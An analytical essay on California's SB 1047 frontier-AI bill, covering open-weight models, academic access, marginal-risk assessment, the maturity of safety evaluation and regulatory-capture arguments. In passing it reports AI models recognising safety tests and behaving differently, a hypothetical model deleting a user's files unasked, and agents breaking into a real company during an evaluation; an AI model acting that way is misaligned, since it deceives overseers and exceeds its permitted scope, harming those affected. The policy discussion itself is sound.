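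Opponents also predicted that companies would leave the state. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, Y Combinator and more than 140 technology companies warned that developers could escape the rules by moving. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters were. The final text did not say this explicitly, and its definition of a developer did not mention California, so courts might have had to decide how far the law reached. Andreessen Horowitz argued both that developers could avoid the bill by leaving and that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, but the bill would have burdened business in other states less if companies could easily avoid it by moving.

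Neither side had strong evidence about whether the bill would drive companies out of California. Andreessen Horowitz cited Tesla's move to Texas and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, both of which preceded the bill. Wiener pointed to San Francisco's recovery after people had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. Taxes, housing and the supply of engineers also affect where companies settle. The firm's closest comparison was Apple and Meta's decision to withhold AI products from the European Union, which is different from moving a company.

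SB 1047 never took effect, so it could not have driven anyone out. SB 53, the transparency law California passed in 2025, is a better test of whether rules for frontier developers drive away companies or investment. But it imposes lighter duties, and legislators cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Even if no startup left because of SB 53, Howard, Li and Ng could argue that SB 1047's heavier liability would have had a different effect.

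## Open-weight models and academic research

A startup that loses access to one company's model can often pay another for a similar one, but researchers who study the models themselves have fewer substitutes because many of their experiments require the weights. Through a paid interface, they send text and get text back, and the company decides which version of the model answers. With the weights on their own machines, researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it processes a request and see which ones change when it refuses. They can fine-tune the model, for instance to test how little extra training removes its refusals. They can also keep the exact file so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later.

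Paid access to a model is least dependable when researchers need to repeat an experiment. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, all outside experiments on it had to stop. A university that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever happens to the developer.

Few universities can train such models themselves. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of the smallest cluster SB 1047 counted as large, would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Adapting a finished model costs far less. Howard's example of a modified Chinese model was Dolphin, whose developer used about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The same share of a $100 million training run is $30,000.

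Researchers outside the largest companies tend to start from model weights that others have released. In its statement against the bill, the AI Alliance reported that Meta's Llama 3 had over a million downloads and that people had uploaded more than 600 models derived from it. It also cited StarCoder, a family of code-writing models from a community of more than 1,200 members in over 60 countries.

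### Li's claims and the text of the bill

Li made the academic case most forcefully, in an essay in Fortune. Universities already had far less data and computing power than the big companies, and she predicted that the bill would be "a death knell to academic AI." She wanted more public investment instead, and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Kohler reported that Wiener answered a similar complaint from Representative Lofgren by pointing to other bills on those subjects.

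When Li's essay appeared on 6 August 2024, the latest version of the bill was dated 3 July, according to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, a critical review, concluded that this revision changed little except the cost threshold. The June text is therefore a fairly good guide to what Li was criticising.

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would have to include a "kill switch" that could shut it down at any time. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models that might be deleted. The bill required the developer to be able to stop the model, which for a hosted model can mean switching off the company's own servers, whereas her wording suggests a mechanism built into every copy. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, notes that developers could choose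 how to shut a model down. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told open-source users that they could "rest easy" because their downloads would contain no kill switch.

Li's reading had some basis in the June text, because one line of the shutdown definition did not mention who controlled the model. The August amendments corrected that line, so the objection no longer applied.

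Another clause gave her fear of deletion a better basis. The committee's summary of the June text lists "deletion of the covered model and the weights" among the orders the attorney general could seek. A court could have ordered deletion only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent, and only against the person responsible for the violation. The order could have ended official downloads and updates, but it would not have erased a copy on a student's computer. The guide to the August text describes court orders only as requiring a developer to "modify or cease its behavior".

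Li also asked how universities could train the next generation of researchers if students had no access to suitable models. No version of the bill placed duties on people who only downloaded and studied a model. Under the June text, students who fine-tuned one would have become developers only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would take the university cluster in the example above nearly a year at full speed. The August text added the $10 million minimum, more than 300 times the cost of a project like Dolphin. Students could have lost access to models only if companies had stopped publishing them.

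Li did not mention a provision in the June text that might have affected academics' access to models. It required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish uniform prices. The committee's summary describes an exception that let operators of computing clusters give academic institutions free or cheaper access, but no such exception for model developers. A company might therefore have been unsure whether it could give a university free use of its paid interface. The August amendments removed the pricing rules.

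Li's last claim about universities was that their models, which she accepted were below the threshold, would cross it if the country rebalanced its investment between private and public AI. She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but the definition that the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted on 19 July required both. A university would have had to spend more than $100 million on the computing for a single model. That is conceivable in a national programme of the kind Li had urged on President Biden, but criminals could misuse such a model as easily as a company's, and she gave no reason why its makers should not have to test it.

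The final text might have exempted some universities. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the California Legislature defined that term to include individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is a state institution, so it probably fell outside the definition, while Stanford, a private university, fell inside it.

Academics would also have had some influence over the thresholds. Any change would have needed approval from a nine-member board that included two academics with expertise in AI and one person from the open-source community, according to the enrolled text reproduced by Legiplex. Those three members could not have blocked a change on their own. No board member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

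### Marcus's reply and the remaining objection

Marcus, the New York University professor, replied to Li in an open letter that the bill did not require developers to foresee every use of a model, only to adopt reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms. He added that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily in discussions at the White House and in Seoul. He pointed out that the kill switch did not apply to open models once they were out of the developer's control, and that a company able to spend $100 million on training was "not exactly 'little-tech'". He also objected that Li favoured regulation in general but proposed nothing concrete against mass casualties or large cyberattacks.

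Marcus was right about the shutdown and the thresholds. His complaint about alternatives was also fair, since Li offered to work with Wiener on a better law but did not describe one. But his corrections were mostly about whom the bill regulated directly. The bill could still have hurt universities, which it exempted, because they depend on companies it covered.

Publishing a model's weights benefits its developer much less than it benefits everyone else, so even a modest legal risk can deter publication. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million by running a model as a service, and expects publishing the weights to be worth another $20 million through free improvements by outsiders and easier recruitment. If its lawyers expect publication to add $30 million in legal costs, the company will still sell the service but won't publish the weights.

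Several duties in the final text could have created that risk. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from derivatives, including those they did not control, whereas the shutdown duty covered only derivatives they controlled. They could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm, and they needed reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications". Context Fund had argued in July that a duty to prevent later modifications would make large open models hard to develop or use in California.

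Context Fund's prediction was too broad for the bill's final text. A developer could have published a model's weights if tests showed that even a modified copy would add little danger. If a model became dangerous once someone removed its refusals, the developer could hardly have published it legally, which is what the bill's supporters wanted. The hardest cases would have been models with unclear test results, because developers could not have known how a court would later judge the risk.

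The AI Alliance had asked for three changes if the bill kept its structure: a workable version of the limited duty exemption, duties that applied only where developers had control, and specific exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. The legislature removed the exemption and limited some duties, including shutdown and incident reporting, to what the developer controlled. It did not adopt general exceptions for open models.

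Meta, which published the Llama models, made the same prediction as Li. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Meta had an interest in predicting harm from a bill it was lobbying against, but it also knew better than its critics how much legal risk it would accept for models it gave away.

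The AI Alliance wrote that the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level", because no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations. It was describing a spring draft that still covered smaller models with similar performance. The cost floor later made the limit less rigid, because open models could grow as computing became cheaper.

Universities would also have kept every open model that already existed. Their disadvantage would have grown as closed models improved and fewer companies published comparable ones. This disadvantage would have mattered most for research on behaviour found only in the most capable models, which may include recognising a safety test and behaving differently during it. Li's objection is at least as strong if alignment is hard, because outside researchers would then have more to find.

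### Measuring marginal risk

Whether losing some open models is justified depends on their marginal risk, which is the danger they add to that already posed by closed models and older technology such as search engines. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this risk for models with widely available weights.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of its method. A table applies them to a hypothetical open model that criminals might use to find flaws in hospital software.

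| Step | What an analyst would do in this case |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Describe the attackers, their skills, the software they target and what the model does for them |
| Analyse the existing risk | Find out how often such attackers succeed without open models |
| Analyse the existing defences | Examine how hospitals already protect themselves, for example with software updates and backups |
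| Show the marginal risk | Compare the success of similar testers with and without the model |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Check whether hospitals could use the same model to find and repair the flaws first |
| State uncertainty and assumptions | Admit, for instance, that the testers may be less skilled than real criminals |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they judged the risk to be low in some cases. They found that earlier studies had reached different conclusions partly because they covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. For example, one study might show that a model gives accurate answers about a pathogen, while another might cover whether an attacker could have found those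 answers without the model.

A shortage of evidence does not settle what the law should require. Opponents of SB 1047 could argue that legislators should wait until someone has shown a marginal risk, while supporters could reply that developers should produce the evidence because they have the model before anyone else. The bill's testing duties would have required developers to produce some of it.

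The bill's exclusion for publicly available information used a narrower comparison than Kapoor and colleagues did, because the information had to be available from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Under this exclusion, a developer could cite a textbook, a website or a weaker model, but not a rival's covered model that already gave the same answers. The unsigned guide to the August text suggests another defence, since judges often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. It is unclear whether this defence would have helped a developer who published the second or third model with the same dangerous ability.

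Two years later the evidence was still incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing every open release with existing tools and closed models, but reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It also explains why a comparison on the day of release is not enough. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasons better than earlier models, which makes misuse more practical if somebody gets around its safeguards. Later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Frontier models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The framework proposes explicit triggers for new evaluations, but once a model has been published, these can only warn people about the dangers of a model that is already in circulation.

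### Outside scrutiny and weights nobody can recall

The AI Alliance made the same case for outside scrutiny as Howard and other critics of licensing, and cited the security record of open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, its programmers publish a fix, and the people who run the server install it because they are the ones an attacker would harm.

The comparison works well for alignment failures. If a model deletes a user's files without being asked to, the user will gladly switch to a corrected version. The comparison works badly for misuse, because the attacker is running the model and has no reason to install a fix. Public scrutiny can still warn potential victims, but it can't stop the attacker from keeping the old version.

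Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, revoke their access and change what the model will do. Once a developer has released a model without controls, he argued, "It's entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He also told the senators that openness benefits most sciences and that the open models of the time carried fairly limited risks. Kohler quotes Bengio dismissing a ban on illegal activity in an open model's terms of service as "a trivial box-checking exercise".

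Developers could share the weights only with approved universities. This would allow most of the experiments that a paid interface prevents. It would also give a company power over which academics may study its product, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model shows how easily such an arrangement fails. Wrongly withholding weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because a developer can publish withheld weights a year later, with a year of research lost, but cannot undo publication. That supports caution about the most capable models, but it is a weak reason to withhold a model that adds little to what people can already do.

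### Open weights after SB 1047

SB 1047 never became law, so nobody could observe its effect on open releases. The clearest case of a government taking frontier models away from the public is the export order of June 2026, which affected Anthropic's closed models. Andreessen Horowitz's example of Meta withholding AI products from the European Union comes closer to Li's prediction, since Meta was then a leading publisher of open weights. It suggests that such a company will sometimes withhold a product in response to a law, but European law differed from SB 1047.

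LeCun has kept defending open models since the veto. At a forum in Seoul in December 2024, he asked governments not to pass laws that make it risky to distribute open-source AI platforms, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *얀 르쿤 "AI 발전 위해선 글로벌 협력·오픈소스 필수"*. He also wanted them to provide computing power and collect public data on their own languages and cultures. He argued that future systems would have to understand every language and culture, and that a single institution on the American west coast could not train them alone. This argument for openness is about who controls information and would still apply if alignment were very hard.

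LeCun repeated this view in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, where he criticised both the export order and Anthropic's decision to reserve its cybersecurity systems for a few large companies. According to Adnkronos' *Yann LeCun*, he saw "great arrogance" in the idea that only a few people are capable of controlling AI. He accepted that developers should reduce risks, but regarded restricted access as political and commercial control. He wanted a free and open base model from which anyone could build a specialised assistant.

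LeCun returned to Seoul in October 2026. By then he had founded the company AMI Labs and was chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's attempt to build a large shared model. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reported that he spoke there about the limits of language models and the need for systems that understand the physical world. Tapestry uses federated learning, which trains one model on data held in different countries or companies without moving the data to a central server. If it succeeds, institutions that cannot afford to train a large model alone could train one together and depend less on companies' willingness to publish weights.

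In a post on 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism". NDTV noted that the history of those restrictions is more complicated. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and had called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

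Amodei's June proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests would prohibit some open releases. LeCun's comparison with printing does not help decide which releases, if any, should be blocked, because a printed book only gives its readers information, while a sufficiently capable model can also carry out part of an attack for someone who lacks the skill.

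## Whether AI safety science is mature enough to write into law

A government that wants to block dangerous models, as Amodei proposed, needs a way to identify them. In August 2024, academic AI researchers argued that nobody had a scientific way to do this. Their statement against SB 1047 objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment", as reported by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill. They expected the bill to weaken California's economy "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". The signatories included faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California.

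SB 1047 relied on both capability assessment and forecasting, because a developer had to test its model and then judge whether the model, or a modified copy, might cause critical harm. Anyone with access to a model can test today whether it finds flaws in a piece of software, but nobody can check a forecast about 2030 until then.

Representative Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar case in three letters that August. In the first, she told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers had no standardised evaluation that could confidently confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models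 cause mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She cited Kapoor and colleagues for this, but they had mainly found that evidence was scarce, not that the risk was low.

Lofgren and seven other House members from California then asked Newsom to veto the bill, again arguing that methods for understanding AI were immature, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024). After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat, told the speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). People who think alignment is hard would agree, but Lofgren and Eshoo saw this as a reason not to pass the bill.

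The governor accepted part of this argument and rejected part. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he thought a California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He also feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He offered no evidence for that prediction, and if it is right, it supports covering more models. His stronger point was that cost and computing power are only indirect measures of danger.

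Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Li was among the researchers who would help the state develop the missing analysis. Ng welcomed the governor's emphasis on evidence. In a letter to his readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he dismissed much of what people called AI safety as "speculative risks that have little basis in science" and called the bill's requirements "security theater".

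### Three objections and the duties they affect

These critics made at least three different claims. The University of California statement suggests that no valid test exists for the capabilities the bill addressed. Lofgren's complaint about missing standards fits a milder claim, that tests exist but nobody has agreed which results make a model too dangerous to release. Ng objected that the risk itself has not been demonstrated. A person can believe any one of these claims without the others, and they would rule out different parts of the law.

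| Duty in the final text of SB 1047 | If no valid test exists | If there is no agreed threshold | If the risk is undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Nobody can apply the rule except in obvious cases | A court has to draw the line | The restriction is premature |
| Assess the model before release | An assessment cannot prove safety, though it may reveal a danger | Developers can test, but may disagree about the results | Testing is a way to find out, if it is cheap enough |
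| Publish a safety protocol | Still possible, including an admission that the tests are weak | Still possible, and shows where each company draws the line | Still possible, at a small cost |
| Have a yearly outside audit | An auditor can check whether the company followed its protocol, but not whether the model is safe | The same | The cost is harder to justify |
| Protect the weights and be able to shut the model down | Unaffected | Unaffected | Harder to justify beyond ordinary security |
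| Report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | Unaffected | Largely unaffected | Unaffected, because reports would supply evidence |

Only the ban on release was open to all three objections. This was a serious weakness, since the ban was the part of the bill that could have stopped a dangerous model. But someone who accepted every objection could still have supported the duties to publish and report. Lofgren and Eshoo called the new public reporting requirements "a positive change" that would give a clearer view of frontier systems "and their true risks", and they endorsed the whistleblower protections. They still opposed the bill, partly because they expected it to harm open-source development and wanted Congress to deal with the subject.

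### What a capability test can establish

To test a model for a dangerous capability, evaluators first describe a threat and turn it into tasks they can safely run. In the next step, called elicitation, they try to get the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools, rewording the instructions or training away its refusals. Finally, they judge what the result means for the marginal risk.

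Evaluators cannot ask a model to help build an actual biological weapon, so they may ask it about laboratory methods instead. A high score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner could use the model to succeed in a laboratory. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they actually tested and whether the two match. Their example was GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason. They warned that officials were already basing decisions about AI regulation on questionable interpretations of such results.

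Some supporters of the bill had similar doubts about the tests. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cited a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mainly reflect a model's general capabilities. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had both signed the academics' letter in favour of SB 1047, so the quality of the tests did not divide the two sides.

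Tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose evaluators try 300 times to make a model help with an attack, and every attempt fails. If such attempts worked 1 percent of the time, evaluators would still see 300 failures about 5 percent of the time. They cannot confidently rule out a success rate just below 1 percent, which would give an attacker nearly ten successes in 1,000 attempts. Even this assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the evaluators.

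The same problem makes it impossible to guarantee that a model is safe. Researchers at Caltech who opposed the bill called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible", and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agreed, because it is hard to elicit everything a frontier model can do. But the bill required developers only to take reasonable care, and the commentary listed the claim that they had to guarantee safety as false.

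The objection to capability tests is stronger if alignment is hard, because models may then behave well only during tests. Researchers could therefore call capability assessment unscientific because they think AI systems are hard to understand and control, so their statement is weak evidence that they considered AI safe.

### Who sets the threshold

Wiener thought Lofgren was exaggerating the lack of standards. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Lofgren was right that final guidance did not exist, but the bill did not require companies to follow such guidance, according to *Setting the Record Straight* by Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener presented the bill's reference to standards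 still being developed as an advantage, because the law could then keep up with the science. He added that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* answered that companies were already doing much of what critics considered premature. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers had promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to check how close their models were to it. They had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. The letter welcomed this but said "we do not think that it should be optional", since a careful company falls behind less careful competitors.

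The promises show that developers thought testing and thresholds were feasible, but not that the tests work or that the thresholds are set at the right level, since each company chooses its own. SB 1047 did not set a common threshold either, leaving courts to compare developers' protocols with one another.

In a message attached to the *Open Letter* for a veto, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that the bill would lead developers to copy one another, because following common practice is the safest defence in court. He predicted that better methods would then carry extra legal risk and safety practice would stop improving. The academics instead expected liability to encourage research into better tests. The bill gave their view some support, because common practice was only one of the factors a court had to consider. But a company's cautious lawyers might still prefer a weak test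 that all its competitors use.

Governments can intervene without an agreed threshold. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, no public standard defined how serious a weakness in their safeguards had to be to justify restrictions. If lawmakers wait for scientific agreement, developers may therefore face improvised decisions, which are harder to predict than a flawed rule they can read in advance.

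### How much evidence of harm to require

Lofgren was right that no advanced model had caused mass casualties. In reply, Wiener cited press reports that experts thought AI models were approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. Gandhi mentioned a study in which researchers built a system from GPT-4 that had rudimentary skill at hacking websites. These were reasons to investigate, but the expert had not measured how much the models added to existing risk, and rudimentary hacking is far less serious than $500 million of damage.

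An absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. The earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. For AI, a past record is even weaker evidence, since each new generation of models can do things its predecessors could not.

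Newsom ruled out waiting for a catastrophe, so the evidence he wanted had to come from other sources, such as experiments, near misses, or trends in what models can do. The companies that build the models hold much of this information, and a legislature that waits for it may have to rely on what they choose to publish.

### Whether high standards of evidence delay the evidence

Casper and colleagues built their main argument on this problem. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Their argument has four steps:

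1. Scientists do not yet understand the risks of AI well.
2. This can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which may be costly and mistaken.
3. Process rules cost much less and produce information about the risks.
4. Lack of evidence is therefore a reason to adopt process rules now.

The third step depends partly on how companies treat damaging information. Casper and colleagues quoted legal advice warning businesses that internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a possible defect, may later help persuade a jury. Without a duty to record dangers, a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to write down as little as possible. A law that only increased liability could therefore reduce the evidence. Requiring records and outside scrutiny as well would make problems harder to ignore.

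They proposed 15 goals for regulation of this kind. At least eight have close counterparts in the final text of SB 1047, including internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, publication of redacted documents, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Another goal was to let courts compare a company's documentation with that of its peers. In February 2025 they found no such rule in any of the seven jurisdictions they examined. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. But SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, so their argument doesn't justify the whole bill.

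Process rules can also fail. If developers must publish the results of bad tests, the public may mistake a pass for proof of safety, which is close to what Ng meant by security theater. A company might also write long documents to satisfy lawyers and learn nothing from them. This danger is smaller, though not gone, if developers must describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, as SB 1047 required.

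Casper and colleagues also compared the calls for evidence with campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation. They warned, however, against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single group. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is mistaken for AI, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the harm turned out to be real. A fair test would also include technologies that people feared but that proved harmless.

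### The position Li and Stoica signed

One of the papers they criticised, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto of SB 1047. Its 17 authors included two opponents of the bill, Li and Stoica. LeCun, Ng and Howard were not among them, though Ng praised a "roadmap" by Dawn Song, another co-author, that was probably this paper.

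Bommasani and colleagues mentioned SB 1047 as a sign that researchers disagreed about the evidence, but did not take a position on the bill. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, and that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They found no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in American and European rules.

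Their recommendations were more favourable to regulation than this suggests. They thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might be useful. They wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a development will happen could still agree on how to respond if it does.

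Casper and colleagues called the paper's milestones "unworkably vague". One milestone was a taxonomy of risks, which arguably existed already. They also complained that its authors endorsed registration, evaluation and incident reporting without specifying what regulators should do about them. This criticism was fair, since a legislator could endorse all the milestones and still postpone legislation.

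In the paper, Li, Stoica and their co-authors expected that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" would probably emerge in the near future, and they wanted new ways of building safe AI "instead of just relying on today's alignment approaches". Their argument against committing too early was about how legislators should act under uncertainty. They did not publicly hold that the alignment problem is solved or that frontier models will stay harmless.

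In July 2025 all 17 authors, joined by three others, went further and recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. They now argued that limited evidence was no reason for policymakers to do nothing, and they acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. This is close to Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. But the group still objected to relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which companies to cover, and it did not endorse a ban on release like the one in SB 1047.

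California's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, took a similar approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft required developers to explain how they tested for catastrophic risks and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, but it did not prescribe standards for safety plans. The committee proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, whereas SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026. The later date suggests that the objection about immature science was partly right about audits.

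The same committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio, on a dilemma: measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Bengio supported SB 1047 and Li opposed it, so people who accept this dilemma can still disagree about a particular bill. Their views depend more on how much harm they expect an unnecessary rule to do and whether they think a mistake could be reversed.

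### Safety evaluation in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their ratings of the biological weapons risk from their newest models. Since testing had changed their assessments, it is hard to argue that such testing is uninformative. But the companies were judging their own products by their own criteria. Li, Stoica and their co-authors noted that researchers still disagreed about what would count as credible evidence that frontier models add to this risk. They also cited press reports that commercial pressure was shortening pre-release testing.

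The evidence on cyberattacks became much more direct in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack was far smaller than the critical harms in SB 1047 and provides no evidence about biological weapons, but it showed that AI agents can break into a real company. Two years earlier, Lofgren could reasonably have called that capability hypothetical. The attack also exposed a failure in the evaluation, because a test of hacking skills should not reach outside targets.

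Other measurements have become harder to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR regarded its own estimates from June 2026 as unreliable. Frontier models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes other results harder to trust.

The claim that no valid test exists is therefore too strong in 2026, at least for finding cyber capabilities. Evaluators still cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and they have no agreed threshold for release. A law that banned every model above a certain time horizon would depend on a number that METR does not trust. A requirement to publish the estimate, the method and the reasons for doubting it would avoid this problem.

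## Regulatory capture and the opponents' own financial interests

Much of the evidence that frontier models are dangerous comes from the companies that sell them, and critics of frontier regulation have long suspected some of them of exaggerating the danger. In October 2023, Ng told an Australian newspaper that certain large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). That autumn, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

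Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Howard feared that it would happen to any licensing board, whatever its proposers' motives. Supporters of SB 1047 also attributed their opponents' position to self-interest. Gandhi, of the bill's sponsor Encode Justice, told The Markup that companies were worried about liability, which was "alien to tech." Both sides were making claims about motive, and each claim should be judged by whether the accused acted as they would have if it were true.

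### How the capture argument works

A company that sells access to a closed model may lose a customer whenever somebody downloads an open-weight model. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, someone who was apparently a Google researcher warned that open-source developers had "been quietly eating our lunch", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. If the capture argument is right, companies with closed models can, instead of building better ones, warn of catastrophe until lawmakers impose duties that only a large company can afford, or that nobody can meet after publishing a model's weights. Aswin Prabhakar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told TechNewsWorld that the difference in resources "creates a moat" around established firms.

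The strategy pays only if a company gains more from a law's effect on its rivals than the law costs it. Suppose that complying with a law costs a closed developer $20 million a year. The developer should lobby for the law if it also keeps $100 million of profit from going to open models, but against it if it protects only $5 million. If the capture argument is right, companies with closed models will support such a bill, or at least ask lawmakers to make it stricter for open models, and publishers of open models will oppose it.

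Sincere people can contribute to regulatory capture without meaning to. Bruce Yandle called this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay. A columnist for Fortune (2023) thought that Andreessen attacked straw men but that the comparison was worth considering.

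Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to put AI research "under lock and key", Business Insider reported. Hinton's departure is good evidence that he was not protecting Google, and it counts against Ng's suggestion that the companies had created the fear. It does not rebut LeCun's charge that Hinton was helping the companies unintentionally.

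### Who lobbied over SB 1047

SB 1047 gave the companies an opportunity to support binding rules. An early California State Senate analysis counted "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters, but by the summer of 2024 no Big Tech company had publicly supported it, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

| Company | How it offered its best models in 2024 | Position the capture argument predicts | Actual position |
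|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Closed | Support | Opposed unless amended |
| OpenAI | Closed | Support | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Closed | Support | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support |
| Meta | Open weights | Opposition | Opposed |
| IBM | Open weights | Opposition | Opposed |

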